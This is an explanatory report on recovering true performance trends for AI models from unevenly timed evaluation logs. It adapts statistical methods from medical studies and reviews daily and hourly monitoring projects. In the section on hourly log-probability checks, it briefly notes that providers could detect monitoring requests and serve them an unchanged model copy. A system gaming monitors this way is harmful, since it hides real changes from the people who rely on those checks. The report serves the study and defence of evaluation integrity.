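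Weighting for dropout made little difference to the estimated depression scores in the first four weeks of the trial. After that, the weighted estimates were higher than the unweighted ones, meaning worse depression, until the two began to converge near week 12. Ignoring dropout had probably made recovery look slightly better than it was, though nobody knows the true scores of the patients who left.

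The method also requires the date of each dropout, but outside testers may not announce that they have stopped testing a model. Stefan and Pullenayegum suggest a cut-off for such cases. For example, researchers could treat a lupus patient who should be seen every six months as having dropped out after two years without a visit.

### Whether a new version continues the old unit

Stefan and Pullenayegum analysed only the citalopram stage of STAR\*D, so a patient's record ended when they changed drugs. The trial continued through further stages, and an analyst studying the whole treatment programme would follow the same patients from one drug to the next. When a company replaces one version of a model with another, an analyst must likewise choose whether to end the record or continue it with the new version.

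Suppose a product's first version averages 80% and then 78% in its two quarters of service, and its replacement averages 82% and then 80%. If the product is the unit, the log continues across the replacement, and a straight line fitted to the four quarters rises by 0.4 points a quarter. If each version is a unit, scores fall by 2 points a quarter as a version ages. The product's average rose from 79% in the first half of the year to 81% in the second, so its users got a slightly better service, but someone who stays on one version should expect it to get worse.

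A 2024 study by Feng and colleagues includes a real example. They used hospital records from around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to simulate monitoring a model that predicts nausea after surgery. Their monitor raised an alarm in late 2020 when they left the model unchanged, but not when they kept retraining it. With retraining, a standard measure of how well the model ranked patients by risk rose from 0.54 to 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The comparison is not quite fair to the unchanged model, because they began monitoring it in December 2019 and the retrained one only in October 2020.

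The choice of unit also affects which weights are needed. If each version is a unit and the company replaces versions because they score badly, each replacement is an informative dropout. The analyst then needs dropout weights to estimate the trend with age. Without them, the surviving versions will make ageing look less harmful than it is. The analyst can still pool the versions to fit one intensity model.

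If the unit of analysis is the product, its record continues when a new version replaces the old one, but the last logged score may come from the old version. Testers may react to that score differently than to one from the new version. The intensity model should therefore include an indicator for the period before the new version's first test, so that the test rate can differ in that period.

Analysts also need a consistent rule for whether a repaired model counts as a new version. If every repair started a new version, each completed version in the running example would have a normal spell followed by a fault, so versions would appear to get worse with age even if the product averaged 78% every year. A model that returns with changes around it, as Claude Fable 5 did with its new classifier, continues the product's record, but its scores no longer describe the same system. The analyst should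 decide how to treat these cases before looking at the scores, because the choice of unit can determine whether the trend rises or falls.

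## How well has the correction worked when the true answer was known?

We can't tell from real patient records whether a correction worked, because nobody knows how the patients were between visits. Statisticians therefore test their methods on simulated patients. They choose the true trend and a rule for who visits when, then give each method only the scores from the visits. A method's bias is the average difference between its estimates and the truth over hundreds or thousands of simulated datasets.

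Which method does best depends largely on the visit rule. IIW works well when visits depend only on recorded facts, so that AAR holds, but it has often done no better than an unweighted analysis when visits depend on something unrecorded.

### Visits with recorded causes

*On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting* tests IIW under favourable conditions in one set of simulations. Each dataset has 100 patients, and a random half get a treatment that raises their score by 0.5. Visit rates depend on the treatment, a fixed patient characteristic and a characteristic that changes over time. Both characteristics also affect the score. The analyst knows all three variables at all times, so AAR holds by design if the analyst uses them all.

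The researchers tried every combination of the three facts in the intensity model, with 1,000 datasets. These are some of the results.

| Facts in the intensity model | Bias in the treatment effect |
|---|---|
| None (no weights) | 0.383 |
| Treatment | 0.383 |
| Treatment and changing characteristic | 0.315 |
| Treatment and fixed characteristic | 0.111 |
| Both characteristics, without treatment | 0.100 |
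| All three | 0.043 |

Without weights, the average estimate was 0.88, while the true value was 0.5. The full model removed 89% of that error, leaving 0.043. The researchers call the full model's estimate unbiased, but the remaining error is about eight times the simulation's margin of chance error, so a small bias probably remains in samples of 100 patients.

Using the treatment alone changed nothing because the weights were stabilised and the treatment was also in the trend model.

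Including an unnecessary variable in the intensity model did little harm. When the changing characteristic affected visits but not scores, adding it left the mean squared error, which counts both bias and noise, at 0.018. The researchers therefore advise including anything that might be related to both visits and scores. For a large fleet of AI models, that would mean including open complaints, the last score and the time since release, even if the analyst doubts that all of them matter. A log with nine gaps between tests has too little data to fit a model with that many variables.

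### Trimming extreme weights

In the same paper, the researchers tested weight trimming, which caps the largest weights at a chosen percentile. Each weight was an intensity weight multiplied by a treatment weight, which is one divided by the probability that a patient would get the treatment they got. They varied how strongly patients' characteristics affected treatment and visits, and tried every cut-off from the 50th percentile to the 100th.

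Trimming reduced bias when the treatment weights caused the extreme values. It did not help when visits caused them, although a cut-off at the 95th percentile then made little difference. The researchers recommend that cut-off whenever extreme weights appear. They applied it to data on malaria in 287 Ugandan children, where it lowered the largest weight from 13.2 to 3.8. The estimated odds ratio for malaria in homes with unprotected water changed only from 1.53 to 1.51.

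Trimming can do more harm in an evaluation log. In an earlier example, testers ran 90 tests in 90 normal weeks but only one test across ten faulty weeks, so that one test needed a weight of 10. Trimming at the 95th percentile would cut its weight to 1 and raise the average from the correct 78% to 79.8%, the same as in the raw log. This would remove the whole correction, because the largest weights belong to the periods that testers neglected.

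Trimming can still be worthwhile for reducing noise, as it was in Stefan and Pullenayegum's simulations of dropout. An analyst who trims should also report the untrimmed estimate and check which periods the trimmed tests came from.

### Mixed models

The simplest rival to IIW is a mixed model, which ignores the test times and gives each unit its own level and often its own slope:

*Y*ᵢ(*t*) = (β₀ + *b*₀ᵢ) + (β₁ + *b*₁ᵢ)*t* + noise.

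Here β₀ and β₁ describe the average unit, and *b*₀ᵢ and *b*₁ᵢ are unit *i*'s departures from that average. Statisticians call these departures random effects and usually assume they follow a normal distribution.

A mixed model can correct for some uneven testing because it averages over units more than over tests. Without slopes, its estimate is a weighted mean of the units' own averages, and a unit with *n* tests gets the weight

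1 / (σ_b² + σ_ε²/*n*),

where σ_b² is the variance of the units' true levels and σ_ε² is the noise variance of one test. If units differ a lot and tests are precise, the first term dominates and all units count about equally, however many tests they had.

Suppose a fleet has 90 deployments that always pass 80% of tasks and 10 that always pass 60%. For ten weeks, testers run a 500-task evaluation weekly on the good deployments and daily on the weak ones. The raw log averages 71.25%, but a mixed model gives 78.0%, almost exactly the fleet's true average. If the log instead covers one week and each test is a single task, noise outweighs the differences between deployments. The mixed model then gives more weight to deployments tested more often, and its estimate falls to 71.8%.

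If faults instead come and go, with each of the 100 deployments faulty for 10 of 100 weeks, every deployment's logged average is 71.25%, so no weighted mean of those averages can be 78%. An ordinary mixed model leaves the whole error in place, while IIW based on an accurate complaint flag removes it.

A more complex mixed model could let each deployment's condition drift over time, and so treat tests on neighbouring days as partly repeating each other. But in the main comparisons, each patient had a permanent level and slope. An ordinary mixed model suits that setup much better than it suits the running example.

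### Which estimates survive a hidden reaction

McCulloch, Neuhaus and Olin (2016), in *Biased and unbiased estimation in longitudinal studies with informative visit processes*, worked out how estimates can become biased when visits depend on patients' hidden levels and slopes, a setting in which AAR fails.

Their main result has a simple form when people react to a unit's current true score. Write *m*(*t*) for that score, without test noise, and suppose that the chance of a visit is proportional to exp(δ*m*(*t*)). If *m*(*t*) has a normal distribution across units, selecting the visited units leaves its variance unchanged but shifts its average by

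δ × variance of *m*(*t*) between units.

Suppose a deployment that is 10 points worse gets twice as many tests, so δ is −0.069 per point. If the deployments' levels have a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance is 25 and the logged average is 1.7 points too low. When all deployments have the same slope, this error is constant, so the trend is still correct.

When deployments have different slopes, their scores spread out over time and the error grows. Suppose the slopes have a standard deviation of 2 points a quarter and are unrelated to the starting levels. After four quarters, the variance is 25 + 4 × 16 = 89 and the logged average is 6.2 points too low. A fleet whose true average never changed would appear to lose 4.4 points in a year. The false decline also gets steeper, because the variance grows with the square of time.

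Comparisons between groups are less affected by the shift. If two versions of a model vary equally across deployments and testers react equally to bad deployments of each, the shift cancels, much as it did in the asthma trial. It also cancels if testers run more tests on the new version regardless of its condition. But if they react twice as strongly to bad deployments of the new version, that version's average is 3.5 points too low instead of 1.7, so it wrongly looks 1.7 points worse than the other.

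McCulloch and colleagues checked the theory on 500 simulated datasets, each starting with 3,000 people who could make up to 25 visits. Estimates of the level and the trend over time were badly biased when visits depended strongly on health. Estimates of the difference between two groups, and of the difference between their trends, had little bias except when visits depended most strongly on health. This was true of both mixed models and unweighted averages, but McCulloch and colleagues did not test IIW.

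A company could therefore judge fairly whether one version is declining faster than another, even from a log that gives the wrong trend for both. Estimating the fleet's own trend is harder.

### Methods that failed under realistic visit rules

McCulloch and Neuhaus's group also interviewed four clinicians who ran patient databases. Many visits were unplanned and happened because a patient felt ill or a doctor was worried, but the databases usually did not record those reasons. Patients also missed visits because of their condition, and the databases did not record why. The group concluded that AAR was unrealistic for such data.

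Neuhaus, McCulloch and Boylan (2018), in *Analysis of longitudinal data from outcome-dependent visit processes*, compared methods under visit rules based on discussions of this kind. Every method gave biased estimates of some effects. Mixed models had the least bias, and they were the only methods that scheduled visits protected against bias.

One of the project's simulations shows why weighting did poorly. Patients made an average of 6.4 visits, and the chance of each visit depended on hidden features of their health, so the analyst didn't have the information needed to calculate the correct weights. The researchers tried IIW with recorded characteristics in the intensity model, then added earlier outcomes. Both versions gave almost the same estimates as using no weights, with errors in the level and the time trend but not in the group comparisons.

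This result is a fair criticism of using IIW on ordinary clinic records, but it doesn't contradict the method's theory, because the simulations violated the assumption that lets the weights cancel out uneven visit rates. An AI team that logs why it ran each test would be in a better position than those clinics.

The two papers' results for mixed models also seem to conflict, with large errors in 2016 and small ones in 2018. The number of visits may explain much of the difference. In the 2016 simulations, the settings where visits didn't depend on health imply only about one visit for every six people, so a mixed model had very little information about each person's level. It had considerably more in the 2018 simulations, with six visits per person.

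### Joint models

A joint model describes the scores and the test times together and lets them share hidden factors. Gasparini and colleagues used a fairly simple version:

visit rate = *r*₀(*u*) exp(β × treatment + *h*ᵢ)

score = α₀ + α₁ × treatment + α₂*t* + γ*h*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ + noise.

The baseline *r*₀(*u*) depends on the time *u* since the last visit. The hidden factor *h*ᵢ affects both how often person *i* visits and what they score, while *v*ᵢ affects only the score. The data determine γ, the strength of the link between visits and scores. If γ is zero, the hidden factor is unrelated to the scores.

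The simulations included 1,000 datasets for each of several visit rules, and each dataset had 200 people followed for five to ten years. When visits depended on the hidden factor, a person one standard deviation above average on that factor visited about 7.4 times as often as a person one standard deviation below. This is close to the seven-to-one ratio in the running example, but in the simulations the difference in visit rates was permanent.

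The table shows how well five methods estimated the effect of treatment.

| What affected visits | Did AAR hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Yes | All five methods were accurate |
| Treatment and last score | Yes | All were accurate or nearly so, except a mixed model that adjusted for each person's total number of visits |
| Treatment and hidden factor | No | The joint model was accurate; ordinary mixed models gave too small an effect, and IIW gave a slightly too large one |

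Gasparini and colleagues ranked the joint model first and the ordinary mixed model second across all the estimates together. IIW had a slight error in the treatment effect and a larger one in the overall level. The error in the overall level grew as visits became more frequent, but the weighted estimates of the trend over time improved.

The second row is the fairest test of IIW, and there it only matched the mixed model, with a slightly worse estimate of the time trend. But the last score had only a mild effect on when the next visit happened. One extra point lengthened the average gap between visits by only 22%, so there was little error for the weights to remove, unlike in a log where a bad score leads to seven times as many tests.

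The third row favours the joint model because Gasparini and colleagues generated the data from that model. Even so, the joint model slightly underestimated the link γ, and its 95% intervals for γ contained the true value only 75% to 83% of the time.

Adjusting for the total number of visits did badly even in the second row. The equivalent in an evaluation log is adding the total number of tests to the model. That total depends on later events as well as earlier ones, and it is a collider, like the occurrence of a single test.

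Gasparini and colleagues then compared the methods on kidney function in 36,527 patients. IIW estimated a difference between men and women about seven times as large as the other methods did. We can learn little about weighting from this result, because gender was the only variable in the intensity model. Women visited about 4% less often than men, so the weights were nearly equal, and they could not correct for sicker people visiting more often within each gender. IIW's larger estimate probably came from counting every measurement almost equally, whereas the mixed and joint models gave each patient their own level.

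### Joint models with the wrong visit rule

*Joint Modeling of Longitudinal Data and Potentially Informative Visiting Process* tested a joint model on simulated data in which visits did not follow the model's assumptions, a harder test than data that match the model. Visits depended on a patient's hidden level, hidden rate of change and last recorded value.

An ordinary mixed model gave biased results. Its estimates of the starting level averaged 18.3, when the true value was 17.5, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 58% of the time. For two terms describing change over time, the intervals contained the true value only 43% and 39% of the time. The joint model's estimates of the trend were nearly unbiased, although its visit model was wrong. Its estimates of the last value's effect on visits averaged 0.104, when the true coefficient was −0.10.

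So analysts should not treat a joint model's explanation of why tests happened as a finding about the testers, even if the model's estimated trend looks sensible.

*Shared parameter modeling of longitudinal data allowing for possibly informative visiting process* (Thomadakis, Meligkotsidou and colleagues, 2024) showed in extensive simulations that a wrong visit model could bias the trend. Models based on the time since the last visit were more robust than models based on calendar time, and adding earlier visit times generally helped. This gives AI teams a reason to keep the whole testing history in the visit model instead of only the current complaint flag and last score.

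### The reply from IIW's side

The closest thing to a reply from proponents of IIW is a paper co-written by Pullenayegum. In *Bias in mixed models when analysing longitudinal data subject to irregular observation*, Garrett, Feldman and Pullenayegum (2024) accept that methods like IIW are sensitive to a wrong visit model, but they dispute the evidence that mixed models are safe.

Much of that evidence came from simulations in which a patient who had visited yesterday was as likely to visit today as a similar patient who had not come for months. Real patients often have appointments, so Garrett and colleagues made the gap between visits depend on the patient's hidden level.

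A mixed model without slopes can be biased because it gives each patient the weight 1 / (σ_b² + σ_ε²/*n*), which still rises a little with the number of visits, *n*. Patients who visit often therefore count for more, and if they are also sicker, the average is wrong. Under the bias formula, the error grows when patients differ more or when the link between health and visits is stronger, and it shrinks when everyone has more visits.

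In their simulations, the error was often small, but they still recommend checking for signs of trouble before relying on a mixed model and, if necessary, using a joint model that includes the doctor's recommended interval. Their reply therefore supports using more information about why visits happened, which also makes AAR more plausible, but it does not re-establish IIW as the best method.

If some deployments in an evaluation log are permanently worse and each has many tests, a mixed model is a strong alternative to IIW. If each deployment moves in and out of faults and the log records what testers reacted to, IIW has the advantage. A joint model is worth considering when testers react to something lasting that the log doesn't record, and there are enough deployments to estimate it. Fitting more than one model is useful because differences between their estimates can help show which of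 these situations applies.

### A weighting problem in AI evaluation

AI researchers have tested a related correction in a case where they could calculate the true answer. The correction is for studies of chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reaches the answer. Some studies measure faithfulness only on questions that the model answered correctly, which can distort the result if those questions are unusual.

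Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the distortion with arithmetic problems. They changed one intermediate value in each problem and checked whether the model's answer changed to the new correct one. A program calculated the correct answer to each edited problem, so they could score all of them, including those the model had originally got wrong.

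The model GLM-5.3 passed this check on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems, but on 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly. The selection error was therefore 7.4 points. The general formula is

selection error = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1),

where *A* is 1 if the model passes the check and *C* is 1 if its original answer was correct. The error is zero when the two are uncorrelated.

Pan and Pan then tried to recover the 50.7% using only the correctly answered problems. They weighted each problem by one over its estimated probability of being answered correctly, given its number of editable operations. Estimating that probability with a smooth curve gave 56.4%, which removed 23% of the error. Using the observed accuracy at each number of operations gave 55.5%, which removed 34%.

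So much error remained because problems with the same number of operations still differed.

| Editable operations | Answered correctly | Passed check, all problems | Passed check, correctly answered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 51% | 42.6% | 49.6% |
| 8 | 36% | 41.5% | 50.0% |

Weights correct each row's share of the total but not the error within the row, as with the complaint flag in the earlier fleet. At eight operations, the correctly answered problems have a pass rate 8.5 points too high, and giving them more weight doesn't add results from the other problems.

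Differences between rows accounted for 43% of the original error, but the better set of weights removed only 34%. Weighting gives more influence to hard problems, where the remaining errors were mostly larger. The smooth curve did worse partly because it underestimated accuracy on one-operation problems, at about 68% instead of 75%. This gave too much weight to those problems, and the model passed the check on nearly all of them.

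The largest weight was 3.8, and the 515 correctly answered problems had an effective sample size of 472, so extreme weights did not cause the error and trimming them could not have explained it. Pan and Pan could not identify what else linked correct answers to passing the check. When they measured difficulty by the size of the change in the correct answer, differences between groups accounted for only 27% of the error.

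This tests inverse probability weighting, not IIW, because results were selected by question rather than by date. The evidence also comes mainly from one model on one kind of problem. In three other models that made some mistakes, the selection errors ranged from 1.6 to 6.0 points, and only the largest was clearly different from zero. Still, the result is a useful warning for anyone who plans to weight an evaluation log by the last score alone, because a recorded fact can predict which results are missing and still explain only a minority of the bias.

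### No direct test on an evaluation log

No published study appears to have applied inverse intensity weighting to a log of AI evaluations. The mathematical argument for the weights applies to any series of measurements, including test scores, if the same assumptions hold. The medical simulations give good reason to expect the correction to fail when testers decide when to test based on something that wasn't recorded.

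The rankings of methods transfer less well to AI evaluation. The simulations usually had at least 100 patients, and the hidden causes of their visits were often permanent, whereas many evaluation logs follow a few AI models whose faults last days or weeks. A mixed model that ranked second in the patient simulations might not rank second on such a log, and a joint model could not estimate hidden differences well from so few AI models.

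AI developers could run a better experiment at modest cost by testing a fleet of models every day, whatever its condition, and calculating the true average. They could then delete results to mimic various rules for when to run extra tests. Applying each correction method to the remaining results would show how much of the error it removed for faults of realistic length and severity. The hourly checks of 189 endpoints by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could support a first attempt, although they measured shifts in a model's word probabilities instead of its pass rate. The experiment would compare the methods on real changes in AI models, but researchers would still have to guess how human testers decide when to run an extra test.

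## How should tests be scheduled and logged so that the trend can be recovered?

A team that plans its testing in advance can avoid most of the problems that weights and sensitivity analyses are meant to correct. It needs some tests whose dates never depend on how the model is doing. It can then add as many triggered tests as it likes, provided it logs which tests were scheduled and which were triggered.

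### A schedule that continues during trouble

In the running example, suppose the team runs one test every week whatever the model's condition and adds six triggered tests in each faulty week. Over 100 weeks the log holds the same 160 tests as before, but 100 of them are now labelled "scheduled". Ninety of those come from normal weeks and ten from faulty ones, so their plain average is 78%. The analyst can calculate this without an intensity model, a record of complaints or any assumption about people's hunches.

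The team can keep to one test a week but draw the hour at random. Every hour then has the same chance of a test, which helps avoid missing faults that appear only at certain times, such as weekends.

An engineer who has run the evaluation every day since Tuesday may skip Friday's scheduled run because it seems redundant. If that happens in every faulty week, the remaining scheduled tests all come from normal weeks and average 80%. Letting each triggered test restart the weekly clock has the same effect. If a scheduled run fails because the service timed out, the team should log the failure and score it by a rule chosen beforehand.

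### Uses for the triggered tests

Triggered tests are good for measuring how bad the faults are. In a year of weekly tests with 50 tasks each, only about five scheduled tests fall in faulty weeks, so the estimated pass rate during faults has a standard error of about 3 points. Adding the roughly 31 triggered tests reduces it to 1.1 points. The standard error of the year's overall average falls only from about 0.80 to 0.75 points, because triggered tests add no information about the normal weeks.

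To combine both kinds of test in one average, the analyst still needs to weight each test by the inverse of the test intensity, which is the scheduled rate plus the triggered rate. The schedule guarantees positivity because it keeps the intensity at or above one test a week, so no test has to represent more than a week.

Scheduled tests also let the analyst check AAR, which an ordinary log doesn't allow. In the fleet with the imperfect complaint flag, testers noticed every fault but the log recorded only the flag. Among deployments without a complaint, the scheduled tests average 79.5%, while the triggered tests, which all fall on the two faulty deployments, average 60%. Under AAR, tests with the same recorded past should have the same average score whatever prompted them, so a gap of nearly 20 points is strong evidence that testers are reacting to something missing from the log. The analyst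 can then rely on the scheduled tests alone, or use the gap to estimate the hidden reaction that a sensitivity analysis would otherwise have to assume.

### The price in precision

Suppose the team runs 52 weekly tests of 50 fresh tasks each. The variance of one test's score, in squared points, is about

0.1 × 0.9 × 20² + 34 = 70.

The first term comes from whether the week is faulty, and the second from chance variation in the tasks. One test therefore has a standard deviation of 8.3 points, and the yearly average has a standard error of 8.3/√52, or about 1.2 points, if the weeks are independent.

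If faults last two weeks on average, the standard error of the model's long-run average rises to about 1.8 points. The standard error of its average for that year is only about 0.8 points, because weekly tests catch most of the faults that occurred.

Estimating a trend takes more tests than estimating a yearly average. The difference between two quarters of 13 tests each has a standard error of about 3.3 points even if weeks are independent, so a true fall from 78% to 76% would be indistinguishable from noise. Running 500 tasks each week instead of 50 would lower the standard error of the yearly average only from 1.2 to 0.9 points, because more tasks do not reduce the random variation in the number of faulty weeks.

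Frequent testing may be too expensive to sustain. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that tested five language models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A sparser schedule that a team can afford for years is more useful for recovering a trend than a frequent one that it soon abandons.

### Regular visits in the medical simulations

Neuhaus and colleagues found that regular visits protected mixed models from bias "but not other methods". Their analyses pooled all the visits, whereas the 78% above comes from the scheduled tests alone, so their finding need not count against this design.

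Pooling scheduled tests with the extra ones reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the team in the running example ran scheduled tests every day and added six more in each faulty week, the raw average would be 76.6%, still 1.4 points too low.

Mixed models do better because regular visits give a reasonable estimate of each patient's level. In the group's simulations, a few regular visits per patient removed much of the bias, and keeping the irregular visits gave more precise estimates than discarding them. But when faults come and go, as in the running example, an ordinary mixed model removes none of the error, even with weekly scheduled tests. In that case, labeling each test helps more than using a better statistical model.

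### Letting chance decide when to test

A team can also respond to complaints and still know the weights exactly if it uses known probabilities to decide at random whether to test. For example, a program could check for open complaints each morning and run a test with probability 0.9 if there are any and 0.15 if there are none. The weights are then 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and 1/0.15 ≈ 6.67.

If a complaint is open exactly when the model is faulty, a 364-day year in the running example looks like this on average:

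| | Days | Tests | Weight | Days represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint open | 36.4 | 32.8 | 1.11 | 36.4 |
| No complaint | 327.6 | 49.1 | 6.67 | 327.6 |

The raw average is 72% and the weighted average is 78%. The weighting works for a single model, because nobody has to estimate how testers behave. It also works if the complaints are unreliable, as in the earlier fleet whose testers looked only at the flag. If the team raises the lower probability to 0.3 in July, the weight for quiet days drops to 3.33 on the same date, and nobody has to model the change.

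Testers who have a hunch could log it before the draw, which would raise the probability of a test that day to 0.9, just as a complaint would. A tester who can't wait for the draw should run the test, label it as an override, and leave it out of the average unless the draw also selected that day.

The lower probability, used on quiet days, needs more care than the upper one. At 0.15, the year's 82 tests give about as much precision as 60 equally weighted ones. At 0.02, each test on a quiet day gets a weight of 50, and the year's 39 tests give about as much precision as eight equally weighted ones. The upper probability, used on complaint days, could be 1 without harming the average. Keeping it at 0.9 leaves a few complaint days untested, which may help the team learn what testing itself changes, such as how soon engineers repair a fault.

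### What to write down

Most of the necessary entries take seconds to record at the time and are nearly impossible to reconstruct a year later.

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Trigger, or "scheduled" | Separates the two kinds of test |
| Time the trigger arrived | Shows whether it came before the test |
| Original date planned for the next test | Identifies early and late tests |
| Probability of a test that day | Gives the weight directly |
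| Task set and version | Shows which scores are comparable |
| Grader version, with the model's answers | Allows regrading |
| Model that answered, client version and settings | Shows what the score describes |
| Decisions not to test, with reasons | Distinguishes harmless gaps from informative ones |

The last entry is probably the easiest to forget. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some outside evaluators withheld their private test questions from Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days. The resulting gap in their logs is unrelated to the model's quality. A gap caused by repeated service failures would look the same on a chart, but ignoring that gap would make the trend too favourable.

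A model's name does not fully identify the system that produced an answer. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese analysis of suspected declines in Claude Opus 4.8, lists things that can change around the model, including the serving infrastructure, the system prompt, the reasoning effort and the version of Claude Code. It finds it hard to argue that Anthropic changed the model itself under the same identifier.

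The choice of grader can affect results more than anything in the running example. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared an automated grader's verdicts on AI-written code with the decisions of people who maintain the software. After an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency, their approval rate was about 24 points lower on average than the automated grader's. It also rose more slowly, with a difference of 9.6 points a year, although METR regards this result as only suggestive. A team that switched from automated grading to human review halfway through a log would record a large drop caused by the switch, and the choice of grader might affect the slope even if the team used the same one throughout.

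Task sets change because people find mistakes in them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes an audit that flagged as broken 200 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. The best models had passed 80.3% of the full set. Sound tasks make up only 72.6% of it, so these models must have passed some of the broken ones. If a tester dropped all 200, the score of a model at 80.3% could land anywhere from 73% to 100%.

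*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset. A log that supports a trend needs this information about the tasks and also the dates, which the proposal leaves out.

Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* argues for revising benchmarks continuously because stale ones give poor information. This conflicts with the need for a stable series, but a team can reconcile the two by running the old and new task sets side by side for a period. If it does this on eight scheduled dates with 500 tasks in each set, it can estimate the difference in difficulty with a standard error of about 0.9 points and link the two series. With 50 tasks in each set, the standard error would be 2.8 points,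 larger than most of the changes the team hopes to detect.

### Two daily trackers

Marginlab, a company independent of AI developers, runs 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro through Claude Code every day. In late January 2026 it reported that the pass rate had fallen from 58% to 54% over the previous month. Because the tests run daily regardless of complaints, informative timing can't explain the fall.

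According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change has to exceed 13.8 points to be statistically significant with one day's 50 results, 4.8 points with a week's 350 and 2.3 points with a month's 1,400. A fall of 4 points therefore passes the monthly threshold but not the weekly one. Over a month, that fall is about three standard errors if the 58% baseline is exact, but only about 2.2 if the baseline also comes from a month of testing. Checking the result daily at the 5% level would also produce about 18 false alarms a year, even if the model never changed.

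An Anthropic employee said at the time that the company had introduced a fault into Claude Code on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. That would affect at most three of the month's daily runs, and each would have had to score about 40 points lower to reduce the monthly average by 4 points. Something else probably contributed, possibly chance.

The tracker later moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and now also records token use, cost, running time and the number of tool calls. qwesr123, in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, quotes Marginlab's policy of always using the latest release of Claude Code and the best available model. The tracker therefore measures the product, and anyone who wants the trend for one model has to split the series at each switch. Larger samples would help, but Marginlab's developer estimated that even 50 tasks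 a day would cost $100 to $150 at API prices. The company used a $200-a-month subscription instead.

LiveNerf, an open-source project that tracks Claude Opus 5.5, chose its questions so that a small number would be more informative. As NinjaHawk (2026) describes in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, the project first asked the model 2,336 questions four times each. About 97% gave the same result every time, so they were little use for detecting small changes. The project kept 78 that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and has run them daily through a fixed version of Claude Code. It chose its threshold for declaring a change in advance. By October 27, 2026, it had run the questions for 34 days without missing a day.

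The model scored 58.4% on the 78 questions in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Neither change reached the threshold, but the smallest change the project could reliably detect over ten days was about 6.6 points. The test is more sensitive than that figure suggests, because a 6.6-point fall on these questions would lower the score on all 2,336 by only 0.2 points if the other results stayed the same. However, the 58% score is a poor guide to how often the model succeeds in ordinary use.

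NinjaHawk also deliberately made the model worse to test whether the panel would detect it. At the lowest reasoning effort tried, accuracy fell by 8.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5, and output tokens fell by 62%. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, with a standard error of 6.3, which is no evidence of a difference. The project's accuracy scores could therefore fail to reveal such a substitution, though token counts might reveal it.

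An audit of 80 questions, including two that the project later excluded, found eight apparently wrong answer keys and about 30 ambiguous questions. NinjaHawk documented these problems and left the panel unchanged. This is sensible for measuring a trend, because a wrong key distorts the score in much the same way every day, while correcting it mid-series would make the score jump.

### Hourly checks for a change

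Chauvin and colleagues made frequent testing cheap by giving up on measuring quality. Their method sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, meaning the logarithms of the chances the model gave them. These numbers vary a little between identical requests because of differences in hardware and in the other requests that a server is processing, so the method compares averages:

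*S* = average over tokens of |mean log probability in one window − mean in the next|.

Each window holds 24 hourly samples. The researchers flagged a change when *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, while asking 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332. The researchers flagged 37 suspected changes among their 189 endpoints, and 34 of these changes were on models with public weights. Two of the 37 were probably duplicates, since they appeared on both the free and paid versions of an endpoint.

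No one outside the providers knows what happened in these cases. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. A change in *S* could come from a worse model, a better one, or new hardware that makes no practical difference. In one flagged case, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software splits up words. Counting alarms therefore can't replace measuring a pass rate.

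The method can also miss real faults. A routing error that affects 0.8% of requests, as one did at first in August 2025, would affect an average of only 0.2 of the 24 samples in a window. Coverage is also limited, because only 23% of the working endpoints that the researchers tried on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. Providers could also learn to recognise the monitoring requests and answer them from an unchanged copy of the model.

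The researchers suggest using the alarms to prompt fuller investigations. The alarms would be good triggers for an evaluation log because a program applies the same rule to every endpoint and records the exact time. Tests prompted only by these alarms satisfy AAR as long as the log includes the alarms, but the tests still need the "triggered" label.

### Testing last month's model today

If a developer has kept every past configuration, it can choose the test dates after the fact. For example, an analyst could draw 52 random dates from the past year, restore the configuration that was running on each one, and test it with today's tasks and grader. The original testers' suspicions would then have no effect on the trend.

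A saved copy has to include the faulty part of the system to reproduce the fault. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to the software around the models, so a saved copy of a model alone would have scored normally. Even a complete copy may not reproduce a fault that depends on heavy traffic.

Anyone can keep a frozen copy of a model with public weights. Testing the copy measures the model rather than any provider's service. A team can also use the copy as a control by testing it alongside the hosted service on every scheduled date. If both scores fall, the likely cause is the tasks, the grader or the team's own equipment. If only the hosted service's score falls, the service has probably changed.

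Outside testers usually can't go back to an earlier state of a hosted service. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's notice that a software rollout had degraded some of Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours in August 2025. After Anthropic rolled the software back, outside testers could no longer reach the faulty version and could only regrade answers they had already saved. A weekly test at a random hour would have had about a one-in-three chance of running during the fault, while a daily test would have run two or three times.
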